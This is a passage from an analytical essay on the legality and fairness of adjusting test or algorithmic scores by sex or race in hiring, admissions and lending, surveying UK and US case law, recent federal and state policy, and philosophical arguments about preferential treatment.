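The judgment also bears on the band of 0.05. The Employment Tribunals quoted police guidance from 2014 that discussed how narrow a band of test scores must be for everyone in it to count as equal. The guidance gave no figure but allowed "some flexibility" because two candidates are rarely exactly equal. It also forbade choosing a less-qualified person simply because of group membership. An employer with good evidence of its test's accuracy could probably defend a narrow band used in a few close decisions. A wide band that decided most appointments would look much more like the Cheshire scheme.

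In a later case, Thames Valley Police gave a detective inspector's job to a minority ethnic sergeant without letting others apply or comparing candidates. Baker McKenzie's *Promotion of minority ethnic employee without any competitive process* reports that three white officers won their discrimination claims, and that the tribunal treated the appointment as falling under section 159. Linklaters' *Positive discrimination* concludes from the case that a competitive process is important. Employment tribunal decisions do not bind other tribunals, but both decisions follow closely from the wording of the Act.

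### Flagging candidates for a human decision

*An Algorithmic Framework for Positive Action* (Thomas, Zilka and colleagues, 2021) proposes a system to separate the algorithm's assessment from the preference. It gives each candidate one of three results: accept, reject or flag for positive action. It uses a counterfactual model, which estimates how the decision about a person would change if they belonged to a different group. The employer can then see which candidates might merit positive action, whereas score repair would simply move them up the list.

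Flagging candidates for human review fits British law better than automatic repair, because a person can compare a flagged woman with the other candidates and decide whether they are equally qualified. But a flag does not prove that they are, because the estimate depends on assumptions about how sex affects the data, and a wrong assumption could flag the wrong people. If recruiters accepted every flagged candidate, the employer would again have a policy of favouring the group. The employer would do better to use the flag as a reason to review an application again, and to record what that review found.

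## When is score repair lawful in the United States?

Employers have much less freedom to repair scores in the United States than in Europe. Since 1991, US federal law has barred them from adjusting test scores by race or sex, even if the test is biased. They can change the test instead, and a rejected applicant may be able to sue if they don't. The ban covers only employment, but other laws make it risky for universities and lenders to repair scores by race.

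### The 1991 ban

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against job discrimination, restricts how employers use test scores in hiring and promotion. They may not adjust the scores of "employment related tests", use different cut-offs or "otherwise alter the results" on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress passed this ban to stop public employment offices from converting scores on the General Aptitude Test Battery by race, but the wording also covers other tests and the other listed characteristics.

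Suppose, as before, that a test scores every woman 5 points too low. In Europe, the employer could argue that adding 5 points only corrects a mistake. In America, the correction would still be an adjustment of scores by sex, so the employer would have to fix the test or find another one.

One federal appeals court has allowed something close to a correction. The FBI required male trainees to do 30 push-ups and female trainees to do 14. Jay Bauer did 29 and sued, relying partly on the 1991 ban. In *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016), the court held that an employer may set different fitness standards for men and women if both standards demand the same level of fitness. In effect, it accepted that a raw count of push-ups understates women's fitness. But the court relied on physical differences between the sexes, so its ruling would be hard to extend to a reasoning test, and even harder to extend to differences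 between racial groups.

The ban does not mention age or disability. The Supreme Court held in 2004 that the federal age discrimination law lets an employer favour older workers over younger ones. Federal disability law does not let people without disabilities sue an employer for favouring disabled people. An employer could therefore probably raise older applicants' scores without breaking federal law. It would still have to check state law, because some states, including New York and New Jersey, also protect younger adults.

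### Is a model's score a test?

Congress did not define an "employment related test". A scored video interview or computer game probably is one, since the applicant performs a task and a program marks it. It is less clear whether a model that ranks CVs counts. A judge who read the words narrowly could say that sending in a CV is not taking a test, while one who looked at the purpose of the ban would notice that the employer uses the score as it would use an exam mark. In 2023 the EEOC told employers that such software could be a "selection procedure", a broader term from its 1978 guidelines, but it took that guidance down in January 2025.

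Whether a CV score is a test matters less than you might expect, because Title VII's general ban on treating anyone worse because of race or sex applies either way. But it does affect how an employer that adds 8 points to women's scores can defend itself. The employer can try to rely on the Supreme Court's rulings about voluntary affirmative action if the score is not a test, but the 1991 ban probably rules that defence out if it is. The 1991 Act's clause preserving lawful affirmative action probably doesn't change this, because it would be odd to read a general clause as permitting a practice that the same Act specifically outlaws.

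### Designing a test or altering its results

Nassau County, New York, gave police applicants a 25-section exam and then counted only nine of the sections. Its advisers chose the nine to keep the exam valid while reducing the disadvantage to black applicants. In *Hayden v. County of Nassau* (1999), a federal appeals court held that this did not violate the 1991 ban, because the county had scored everyone in the same way. Gottfredson, the critic of the earlier job-test adjustment, objected that the county had dropped almost everything that tested reasoning. The ban does not prevent an employer from narrowing the gap between groups' scores by testing fewer abilities.

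The Supreme Court was stricter about a change made after the results were known. In 2003, New Haven, Connecticut, held exams for firefighters seeking promotion. On the exam for lieutenants, 25 of 43 white candidates and 6 of 19 black candidates passed, an impact ratio of 0.54. Under the rules for filling the vacancies, the city could not have promoted any of the black candidates at that point. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. White and Hispanic firefighters who had done well then sued.

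The successful candidates won *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) by five votes to four. The majority held that discarding the results because of those candidates' race was disparate treatment, unless the city had a "strong basis in evidence" for believing that it would otherwise lose a disparate-impact case. The low pass rates were not enough without strong evidence that the exams were not job-related, or that the city had refused an equally good alternative with a smaller racial effect. Even with that evidence, the ruling would have allowed the city to discard the exams but not to rescore them by race.

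New Haven might have tried something milder. It could have given the oral exam more weight, or grouped close scores into bands. The majority thought that changing the weights could well violate the 1991 ban, and that adopting bands after seeing the results, to make minority candidates' scores look higher, would certainly do so. Either change would have applied to every candidate alike, so using one formula for everyone is not always a defence. (Bands can be lawful if the employer adopts them because small differences in score mean nothing. Another appeals court had accepted Chicago's use of them in its fire department on that ground.)

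The majority also said that Title VII does not stop an employer from considering, before it gives a test, how to design it to offer people of every race a fair opportunity. This helps an employer that checks a model on last year's applicants, removes a penalty for career breaks and then scores this year's applicants. But an employer is in much the same position as New Haven if it scores this year's 1,000 applicants, sees 81 men and 19 women at the top, and retrains the model until the list is more balanced. When a firm updates its software every week, it may be hard to tell whether a change is part of designing the test or a response to its results.

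### Voluntary affirmative action

The Supreme Court has twice upheld voluntary preferences under Title VII. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), a Louisiana aluminium plant reserved half the places on a new training scheme for black employees. Black people made up 39% of the local workforce but less than 2% of the plant's skilled craft workers. The plant rejected Brian Weber, a white employee, and admitted black colleagues with less seniority. Title VII provides that employers are not *required* to give preferential treatment to correct an imbalance, and the majority inferred that they may choose to. It stressed that the plan was temporary, addressed a clear imbalance in jobs that had long been segregated, and did not cause white workers to lose their jobs or bar them from the training.

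In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a California agency's decision to promote Diane Joyce to dispatcher over Paul Johnson, although he had scored 75 in an interview and she had scored 73. None of the agency's 238 skilled craft workers was a woman, and the agency took sex into account along with other factors.

If the agency had added 3 points to every woman's interview score, Joyce would have led by 76 to 75. Since 1991, this adjustment would probably have been unlawful, even though it would have given the same person the job for much the same reason. American law has given managers more freedom to weigh sex in a final decision than to use a formula that fixes how much it counts. This is unfortunate for anyone who wants preferences to be open and limited, because a known 3-point bonus is much easier to check than a manager's judgment.

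### Is a fair model like a bonus for race?

The University of Michigan once scored undergraduate applicants out of 150, and 100 points generally secured a place. Every applicant from an under-represented minority automatically got 20 points, compared with 12 for a perfect SAT score. In *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003), the Supreme Court held that the automatic points violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, because the university gave them without considering each applicant as an individual.

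Ho and Xiang (2020) argued in *Affirmative Algorithms* that courts would probably find most methods for equalising a model's results between groups unlawful, because an algorithm has to give race a definite numerical effect, which the admissions cases forbid. They found a better legal basis in rulings on government contracts, where courts have allowed explicit racial preferences that remedy a public body's own past discrimination. On this view, an adjustment must match the harm that the body caused. If a city's past discrimination caused 3 points of an 8-point gap, the city might be able to justify adding 3 points, but not the other 5.

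That would require good evidence about causes, which Ho and Xiang acknowledge by calling for more research on causal inference. It also answers only the constitutional objection, so in hiring the city would still have to show that it wasn't violating the 1991 ban.

Bent (2020) was more optimistic, concluding in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* that both Title VII and the Constitution leave room for designers to consider race, and that the protection in *Weber* and *Johnson* should extend to voluntary algorithmic plans. He also recommended looking for ways to pursue a racial aim with a model that does not itself use race. Score repair does not meet that condition because it needs each applicant's group to produce the score.

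In *Race-Aware Algorithms*, Kim (2022) argued that both sides of this debate should first have asked whether a method discriminates at all. Asking whether affirmative action law can excuse the method assumes that it discriminates against white people. A designer can use data on race to discover that a model works badly for black applicants, and then collect better data, without treating any white applicant worse. White applicants also have no right to benefit from a model's earlier mistakes.

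Her argument is persuasive for changes that make a model more accurate, but much less so for score repair. Even if the repair is an accurate correction, two applicants with the same raw score get different final scores because of their race, and a court is likely to call that discrimination before it considers which score was more accurate.

### Students for Fair Admissions and Ames

Ho, Xiang, Bent and Kim all wrote before *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), in which the Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Both universities considered applicants individually and used no fixed points for race. The majority still found that the programmes had aims too vague to measure, relied on stereotypes and had no end point. It reasoned that, because places were limited, giving some applicants an advantage because of race disadvantaged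 others. Universities may still consider what applicants write about how race has affected their lives, provided the university judges each applicant's own qualities or experience.

Full repair by race would be harder to defend than what the universities did, since it adjusts the score of every member of a group by formula. The ruling therefore supports Ho and Xiang's prediction about the admissions cases. Their alternative remains possible in principle, because the majority still recognised an interest in remedying specific, identified discrimination that broke the law.

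In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously held that courts cannot demand extra evidence from plaintiffs because they belong to a majority group. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, had sued her employer, saying it had passed her over for a promotion and given it to a lesbian colleague. Lower courts had required the extra evidence from her. After the ruling, a man who loses a job to a woman with a repaired score has the same burden of proof as a woman who alleges discrimination. The Court did not rule on affirmative action, so *Weber* and *Johnson* remain in force.

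### Federal policy since 2025

In April 2025 President Trump issued an executive order to end disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". Allen and Timko report in *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition* that on 30 September the EEOC stopped investigating complaints based only on disparate impact.

The Justice Department gave its legal reasons in a June memorandum to the EEOC, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). It argues that employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions by race to avoid it, as New Haven did, and that the government may not pressure them into this. It concludes that unequal results should count only as evidence that an employer probably discriminated on purpose.

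On this reading, an employer can easily defend a test. The Office of Legal Counsel would presume that aptitude tests and SAT scores are job-related, and would hold an employer liable only for a practice with no plausible connection to the job. The applicant would have to prove that the specific practice caused the gap and that an alternative would work as well and cost no more. If the alternative's cost or effectiveness was reasonably debatable, the applicant would lose.

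Former leaders of the EEOC called the memorandum "legally flawed". According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, they objected that Title VII has always covered practices that "tend to deprive" people of opportunities, and that the Justice Department relied heavily on an opinion in *Ricci* that only Justice Scalia signed. They also warned that the memorandum would let employers use AI screening tools without checking that the tools measure anything relevant to the job. The objection about *Ricci* is strong, because the majority explained how an employer could comply with both prohibitions and left the constitutional question open.

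The Office of Legal Counsel's memorandum also covers employers who want to give preferences. It mentions an argument that recent rulings have "fatally undercut" *Weber* and *Johnson*, without quite adopting it. It concludes that, at a minimum, an employer may use race only to remedy specific past discrimination, which is a stricter test than the one in *Weber*. On 29 June 2026 the EEOC voted to withdraw its 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action, saying that they conflicted with Title VII and later Supreme Court rulings (EEOC, 2026). Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) points out that employers can no longer defend themselves by showing that they relied on the guidelines in good faith.

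None of this changes the statute. Husch Blackwell notes that the memorandum does not bind federal courts, that only the Supreme Court can overturn *Weber* and *Johnson*, and that private applicants can still sue over disparate impact. Under the policy, federal agencies are less likely to act against an employer that leaves a gap between groups alone, and more likely to act against one that tries to close it through preferential treatment. The EEOC's national enforcement plan of 4 June 2026 puts intentional discrimination ahead of disparate impact, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Opinion Finds EEOC Disparate Impact Liability Guidelines Unconstitutional* (2026).

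### The states and Colorado's lost exemption

Several states had moved in the opposite direction before the memorandum appeared. New York wrote disparate impact into its human rights law in December 2025. California and New Jersey adopted detailed rules that incorporate the federal guidelines on selection procedures, so the guidelines could still apply there after the EEOC withdraws them. Illinois banned the use of AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment, even an unintended one. Allen and Timko say that an employer in California can also cite its own bias testing as part of its defence.

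These laws push employers to examine their tests, but they cannot authorise score repair by race or sex, because Title VII overrides any state law that permits a practice it forbids.

Under Colorado's 2024 AI law, which never took effect (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*), a company would not have committed algorithmic discrimination by using a system solely to widen a pool of applicants or customers in order to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. Colorado repealed and replaced the law on 14 May 2026, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The narrower replacement applies from 1 January 2027, but Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported in October that enforcement was on hold after a lawsuit by the AI company xAI.

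The old exemption would have done little for score repair anyway. Widening a pool is outreach, while repair changes who gets selected from it.

### The risk of leaving a gap alone

Derek Mobley, who is black, over 40 and disabled, sued Workday in 2023, alleging discrimination on all three grounds (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). Many employers use Workday's software to screen applicants. Mobley says it blocked him from more than 100 jobs before the employers had considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026). One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

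In July 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims go ahead. She reasoned that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had given it the job of rejecting applicants. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. Workday had told the court that its software rejected 1.1 billion applications in the period concerned. In June 2026 a judge again refused to dismiss claims against the company (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*).

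Nobody has yet proved that Workday's software discriminates, and the company denies it. But the case shows that a vendor that doesn't correct a score gap between groups can face years of litigation, even when federal agencies have lost interest. One vendor's score may also affect the same person at a hundred employers, so a flaw in it is more damaging than a flaw in one firm's exam.

If the software puts people at a disadvantage, the lawful remedy depends on the characteristic involved. Workday could not safely add points to black applicants' scores, because of the 1991 ban. Adding points for older applicants would raise no such problem under federal law, and the Office of Legal Counsel expressly left age discrimination out of its memorandum. An age claim may be harder to bring elsewhere, however, because federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have held that the age discrimination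 law allows disparate-impact claims by employees but not by job applicants.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

An employer can often reduce a gap between groups without adjusting anyone's score based on group membership. Under Title VII, an applicant can successfully challenge a job-related test that has a disparate impact by proving that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact. Alternatives to a written exam may be few and expensive, but a machine learning developer can train hundreds of models on the same data, using different features, weights and settings, and many will predict about equally well while ranking people differently.

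To run the search, the employer first decides what the model should predict and how accurate it must be. It then trains many models and measures each one's accuracy and impact ratio on past applicants. Of the models that are accurate enough, it picks the one with the highest ratio and checks it on fresh data, because the best result among several hundred models is usually partly luck. The employer uses sex or race to compare models, but the chosen model can score new applicants without either.

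In the example of 500 men and 500 women, the original model put women 8 points behind men and selected 81 men and 19 women. Suppose a second model predicts job performance equally well but puts women only 3 points behind, with the same spread of scores. It would select 63 men and 37 women. That still falls short of the four-fifths rule, and the employer might find no equally accurate model that does better. Full repair would select 50 men and 50 women with either model. But the second model can also change the order of the women, so it may rank capable women higher if the first model underrated them. Repairing the first model's scores would have kept those women at the bottom.

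In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023), Black, Koepke, Kim and colleagues argued that companies should have a legal duty to make a reasonable search of this kind. Their case is strongest when the models are equally accurate, because the employer then has little reason to keep the one with the larger gap.

The question is harder when the second model is slightly less accurate. Suppose its predictions have a correlation of 0.29 with job performance and the first model's have 0.30. The Office of Legal Counsel would presumably say that the employer need not switch. According to Allen and Timko, an applicant in New Jersey may win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative even if it is not equally effective. New York's law refers to a business necessity that a less discriminatory alternative could not meet, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Adds Explicit Disparate Impact Claim to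 Job Bias Law* (2025). An employer that recruits nationally might therefore have to search for less discriminatory models regardless of the federal government's position.

The main legal danger is the employer's motive. A man whom the first model would have selected could argue that the employer chose the second because it selected fewer men. The Office of Legal Counsel supports this kind of argument. It states that even a race-neutral step is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance, and cites a dissent by Justice Alito from a case that the Supreme Court declined to hear. Its position is also hard to reconcile with its own account of disparate impact. If an employer can be liable for refusing an equally good alternative with less impact, it must be allowed to adopt one because it has less impact.

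An employer can reasonably rely on *Ricci* if it completes the search before it scores the applicants. The table shows the rough legal position of the main methods for closing a gap between men and women or between racial groups.

| Method | One formula for everyone? | Likely position in hiring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score repair, bonus points or separate cut-offs | No | Banned if the score is a test, and very risky if it is not |
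| Changing weights or adding bands after seeing applicants' results | Yes | Risky, because of *Ricci* |
| Removing a faulty question or feature before use | Yes | Usually lawful |
| Choosing the least discriminatory of several equally accurate models before use | Yes | Probably lawful, though the federal government might object |
| Training a model to reach a fixed share of women | Yes | Uncertain, and weaker if accuracy falls |

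The last two methods can produce the same model. An employer would be in a better legal position if its records showed that it first set the accuracy it needed and then looked for the smallest gap, rather than starting from the share of women it wanted.

### Admissions and lending

The 1991 ban does not apply to universities. This makes little difference for race, because *Students for Fair Admissions* covers public universities and private ones that receive federal money, which almost all do. Universities also have less reason than employers to fear a lawsuit over a score gap they don't correct. Title VI, the law on race discrimination in federally funded programmes, has no equivalent of the disparate-impact provisions in employment law, and the Office of Legal Counsel notes that the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its own Title VI rules in December 2025.

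A private college could probably repair applicants' test scores by sex, because the federal law on sex discrimination in education exempts undergraduate admissions at private colleges. Public universities do not have that exemption, and the University of Georgia lost a case in 2000 after giving men extra points because it had too few of them. More women than men now apply to many American colleges, so using repair to balance a college's intake could easily help men.

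Universities have the most freedom to adjust scores by characteristics that federal law does not protect, such as family income. Ling and colleagues simulated a deduction by wealth group, which would not classify anyone by race. A rejected applicant could still claim that the university used wealth as a cover for race, but would probably need evidence that it chose wealth for that purpose.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. As in Europe, raising women's credit scores could be unlawful even if no man lost a loan. The Act does allow special credit programmes for groups that would otherwise lack access to credit, but a lender has to design such a programme for a specific need, which is very different from repairing every applicant's score. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed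 stopping commercial lenders from using race or sex in these programmes, and removing disparate impact from its rules under the Act. A lender would need to check the current rules before relying on a special programme or on disparate impact.

Adjusting scores by race carries a further legal risk, because a federal law from 1866 bans racial discrimination in private contracts, including loans. In 2024 an appeals court held that a venture fund probably broke this law by offering $20,000 grants only to businesses owned by black women.

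Score repair also faces a practical obstacle, because outside mortgage lending the rules generally stop lenders from asking for an applicant's race or sex, which a repair requires. Lenders can still estimate race from surnames and addresses to compare models, since errors about individuals matter less when a lender is only measuring averages. The online lender Upstart agreed in 2020 to let a law firm examine its model in this way. When the review ended in 2024, Upstart and the firm still disagreed about whether Upstart should adopt an alternative model with smaller racial gaps that might have been slightly less accurate.

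## Is score repair just?

An employer that adds points only to cancel a bias in its test is trying to judge everyone accurately, which few people would call unfair. A repair that goes further is harder to defend. Suppose the test in the example of 500 men and 500 women is accurate, and the women score 8 points lower on average because fewer of them have had good training. Full repair then gives 31 of the 100 places to women who are less well prepared than the men they replace.

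Philosophers have argued about preferences like this since the early 1970s, mostly with race and quotas in mind. In *The Morality of Preferential Treatment* (1984), Sadurski held that quotas, targets and extra points all have the same moral status, because each gives the favoured group an advantage in the competition. Full repair selects the same people as a proportional quota, so these arguments apply to it too.

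### Compensation

In 1973 the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson defended preferential hiring as a way for a community to make amends to the women and black people it had excluded from jobs. She compared it to choosing a veteran over an equally good candidate for a civil service job. She defended the preference only between equally qualified people, though she thought the argument might extend to other cases. Her argument as it stands supports a tie-break, while full repair lets a woman overtake a man who scored up to 8 points more.

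Critics objected that the preference compensates and burdens the wrong people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Affirmative Action*, they argued that well-qualified women and black people are probably the members of their groups least harmed by past wrongs, while young white men applying for their first jobs are the least likely to have committed those wrongs. Score repair has both faults. A woman whom discrimination set back by 20 points gets the same 8 points as a woman it never affected. Only men with raw scores between 69.8 and 72.8 are made worse off. A man with a score of 85 loses nothing, though he may have benefited just as much from other people's exclusion.

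Mary Anne Warren replied in 1977 that a man who loses a job to a preference has probably gained from sexism at other times in his life, and that the woman who gets it has probably suffered from it. James Rachels argued similarly that some white applicants have better qualifications only because they never faced the obstacles that black applicants did. Both claims may well be true on average, but neither a quota nor a score repair involves checking whether they are true of the individuals who win or lose places.

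The practical defence is that nobody can investigate every applicant's history, so group membership has to be used as a proxy for it. This argument was stronger in 1973 than it is now for an employer whose software already processes each applicant's schooling and career.

### Compounding earlier injustice

The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman starts from what the employer does now. In 2018, she argued that people have a duty not to compound an earlier injustice, even one they had no part in. One of her examples is an insurer that charges a woman more for life cover because her partner beats her. The insurer may be predicting her risk accurately, but it is using the wrong done to her as its reason for making her still worse off.

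An employer does something similar if it rejects women whose scores are lower because earlier employers refused to train them. This argument explains better than Thomson's why an employer with a clean record should care about the gap. It also makes the cause of the gap matter. If the women had turned down the training, rejecting them would not compound an injustice.

Hellman treats the duty as one reason among several, so other reasons can outweigh it. A hospital should not appoint a surgeon who lacks the skills, however unjustly she missed the training. The duty also concerns what happened to particular people, which is a more serious difficulty for score repair. The repair raises the score of a woman who had excellent training, and so suffered no injustice of this kind, but not the score of a man who missed the same training because he grew up in unjust poverty. The argument more directly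 supports hiring capable people of either sex who lack training, and then training them.

### Equality of opportunity by rank

The economist John Roemer's theory of equal opportunity, set out in a 1998 book, comes closest to the mathematics of score repair. Roemer divides people into "types" according to circumstances they cannot control, such as their parents' income. Within each type, he measures effort by rank, because circumstances also affect how much effort people make. In his best-known example, the typical steelworker has smoked for 30 years and the typical professor for 8. Roemer regards the two as equally responsible, since each is in the middle of their type. He argues that people at the same rank in different types should get the same result.

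To see how this relates to repair, let p_g(u) be the chance that a person at rank u in type g gets a place. Roemer's rule finds the worst-off type at each rank and makes the average of those worst results as high as possible:

∫₀¹ min_g p_g(u) du.

If the employer selects a fixed share k of the applicants, this number cannot exceed k, because the lowest chance of selection at any rank is never above the average chance at that rank. It equals k only when, at almost every rank, all types have the same chance. Full repair meets this condition because it gives a man and a woman at the same rank the same score. A lottery among all the applicants would also meet it, but of the rules that do, full repair is the one that selects higher ranks first. So if sex is the right set of circumstances and a person's rank reflects effort, full repair carries out Roemer's rule.

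Neither condition is easy to meet. Ranks within a group also reflect talent, luck and family background, and grouping people by sex or race alone leaves most of those differences inside each group. Christopher Edley, who led President Clinton's review of affirmative action, recalled that his colleagues kept returning to the question of why a college should prefer a black neurosurgeon's son to a white coal miner's son.

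Suppose the neurosurgeon's son scores 64 and the miner's son 66. Black applicants average 52 and white applicants 60. In each race, half the applicants come from rich families and half from poor families, and the rich half averages 12 points more. The standard deviation within each of these four groups is 8.

| Compared with | Neurosurgeon's son outscores | Miner's son outscores |
| --- | --- | --- |
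| Applicants of the same race | 88% | 72% |
| Applicants of the same race and family wealth | 77% | 93% |

Repairing scores by race alone puts the neurosurgeon's son well ahead, while repairing them by race and family wealth puts the miner's son ahead by about as much. Roemer's theory supports the second repair because family wealth, like race, is a circumstance the applicants did not choose.

It is hard to say where to stop adding circumstances. In *Equal Treatment and Compensatory Discrimination* (1973), Thomas Nagel thought that separate standards for different groups would be unstable, because the same reasoning leads to compensating individuals. If that reasoning were taken to the limit, every applicant would be the only member of their type, and the employer would learn nothing from rank.

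People also disagree about when opportunity should be equal. One can apply Roemer's rule to places at medical school and still want hospitals to appoint the best surgeons who graduate. John Rawls seems to have given preferences a smaller role. *Rawlsian Affirmative Action* (Taylor, 2009) quotes Samuel Freeman's report that Rawls did not count preferences as part of fair equality of opportunity, but said in lectures that they might be a proper temporary remedy for the effects of past discrimination.

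### Integration

In essays published in 2002 and 2004, Elizabeth Anderson argued that democracy needs integrated workplaces, schools and elites because Americans of different races live largely apart, and leaders drawn from one part of a segregated society will not know the problems of the rest. If integration is the aim, race itself is the relevant characteristic, whichever son has had the harder life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that a college pursuing this aim should choose the neurosurgeon's son, even if the miner's son is more deserving.

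However, the argument fits score repair poorly, because it supports giving a group a share of the positions, while repair equalises selection rates among applicants. If women are a tenth of the applicants, full repair gives them a tenth of the places, which may leave the department almost as male as before. The argument is also stronger for some decisions than others. Integrating a police force or a law school could plausibly change how people are governed, but the effect of integrating a list of approved borrowers is less clear.

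Anderson's case also depends on whether preferences increase integration. The legal scholar Richard Sander calculated in 2004 that American law schools would produce more black lawyers without racial preferences, because fewer students would struggle at schools too demanding for them. If he was right, preferences at law schools work against integration of the profession. Other researchers dispute his finding, and better data from universities would help to settle the question.

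A further objection is that preferences may never end. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, John Robertson argued that quotas do nothing about the poverty and oppression that keep black people out of the professions, so quotas would be needed for as long as those conditions lasted. Score repair partly avoids this problem. If the gap between the groups falls from 8 points to 3, full repair adds only 3, and it adds nothing once the gap has gone. But repair does not close the gap, so it could still go on for generations.

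### Do the best qualified have a right to the place?

Alan Goldman argued that rational people choosing rules for their society would want the most competent applicant to get the job, because this rewards productive effort and makes everyone better off. Many people add that the best candidate deserves the job. Mulligan, in *Uncertainty in Hiring Does Not Justify Affirmative Action*, describes a common view that hiring someone less qualified is unjust to the best-qualified candidate.

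When opportunities elsewhere are unequal, Goldman thought applying the rule may "simply compound injustices", so he accepted temporary departures from it that would make opportunities more equal later. A repair might qualify if it helped women into jobs where they got the training they had missed, but not if it raised their scores every year without affecting anyone's training.

The claim to the job also belongs to the most competent person, who may not be the highest scorer. If the correlation between scores and job performance is 0.3, a man who outscores a woman by 8 points will be the better worker only about 57% of the time. At a correlation of 0.8, the figure is about 77%. A weak test therefore gives the higher scorer a weak claim, but it doesn't give the lower scorer a better one. An employer that wants the best workers and has no other evidence should still follow the scores.

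Nagel argued that this system of rewards is itself unjust, because pay and status depend on talents that happen to be in demand, and people do not earn their natural gifts. He concluded that justice does not require preferences, but that they are not seriously unjust either, because the system they depart from is already unjust. This defence is rather limited, because a man who spent years preparing after a firm promised its jobs to the highest scorers can complain that the firm broke its word, whatever is wrong with the wider economy. His complaint is weaker if the firm announced in advance that it would repair scores.

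Ronald Dworkin denied that applicants have any right to be judged by a particular score. In The New York Review of Books, he discussed Marco DeFunis, a Jewish applicant rejected by the University of Washington's law school, which would have admitted a minority applicant with the same grades and scores. Dworkin argued that law schools use tests because the community benefits from having intelligent lawyers, and that if the community also benefits from having more black lawyers, a school may take that into account too.

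Dworkin accepted that DeFunis had a right to "treatment as an equal", meaning that the school must give his interests the same concern as anyone else's. This does not always require equal shares. A parent with one dying child and one uncomfortable child does not show equal concern by tossing a coin for the last dose of medicine. Dworkin made a similar argument about merit in a later New York Review of Books essay on Allan Bakke, a white applicant rejected by a medical school. Quick hands count as merit in a surgeon only because they help the surgeon serve patients.

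This reasoning could also justify excluding black people. Dworkin imagined a Texas law school in the 1940s that admitted only white students because law firms would lose clients if they hired black lawyers. He answered that nobody should lose a place because of other people's prejudice or contempt. The Texas policy fails this test because it acts on the clients' prejudice, while the school that rejected DeFunis did not hold him in contempt. One reader replied in The New York Review of Books that courts would be safer with the simpler principle that all racial discrimination is wrong. This is a reasonable worry about judges and officials, who may be bad at telling good purposes from bad ones, but it does not show that DeFunis had a right to the place.

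Dworkin's view still limits what an employer may do. He thought it would be wrong for a school to charge double fees to a few middle-class students chosen by lot, even to pay for scholarships, because the school could spread the cost among everyone able to pay. By the same reasoning, an employer should not make 31 men bear the whole burden of a repair if it could get a similar result by training more women or by finding an equally accurate test with a smaller gap.

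### Stigma

Preferences may also harm the people they are meant to help. Sadurski distinguishes the objection that other people may think less of the group from the objection that its members may think less of themselves. He replies to the first that a preference does not have to create stigma. Preferences for war veterans, for example, do not mark them as inferior, and he expects the same for other groups if the public is convinced the preference is fair.

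That helps decide whether the stigma is deserved, but a new recruit suffers from her colleagues' doubts either way. In experiments published in 1992, Madeline Heilman and colleagues found that people rated a woman as less competent when told she was an affirmative action hire. Later work by Heilman suggested that clear evidence of success could remove the effect. As for self-respect, Dworkin thought that black people who found the programmes degrading had misunderstood them, but he still counted their feelings as a harm.

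Score repair could extend the doubts to women who did not need it. In the example, the employer hires 50 women, 19 of whom would have been hired on their raw scores. A colleague who knows only that the firm repairs scores may doubt all 50. The firm could tell the 19 that they did not need the repair, but that would identify the other 31. It would be better to give every recruit a fair chance to prove herself quickly, especially if the test is a weak guide to performance.

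### Levelling down

A repair can also make the groups equal by harming one of them. In the earlier lending example, lowering the men's scores to match the women's means fewer men get loans and no more women do. Parfit made the best-known objection to this kind of equality in *Equality or Priority?* (1995). If inequality is bad in itself, a disaster that makes the better-off as badly off as everyone else must be an improvement in one way. Parfit found it hard to believe that a change could be an improvement in any way if it is worse for some people and better for nobody.

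Egalitarians such as Larry Temkin accept the conclusion but reply that a change can be better in one way and much worse overall. They can therefore value equality without recommending that the lender refuse the men. Parfit described an alternative, the priority view, on which benefits matter more the worse off the recipients are. On this view, there is no reason at all to take loans from men if no woman gains.

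The midway target is a closer case. About 39 men lose loans and 22 women gain them, so the priority view supports it only if a loan to one of these women matters nearly twice as much as a loan to one of the men. Raising the women's scores to the men's distribution gives loans to about 61 more women without taking any from men, which is better for applicants on either view, provided that the new borrowers can repay.

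Levelling down also doesn't improve the result under Roemer's formula. In the lending example, the formula gives 3.6% for the raw results, which is the share of ranks at which both men and women get loans. Lowering the men's scores leaves the figure at 3.6%, using the midway target raises it to 8.1%, and raising the women's scores raises it to 15.9%.

Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell argued in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) that many fairness methods level down by default, because they require only equal results, however the groups reach them. They recommend setting a minimum standard for every group and raising those below it. Suppose a screening program finds 90% of cancers in white patients and 70% in black patients. A developer could equalise the rates by making the program miss more cancers in white patients, which would help nobody. Or the developer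 could lower the threshold for flagging black patients, so that the program finds more of their cancers, although more healthy black patients would then have unnecessary follow-up tests.

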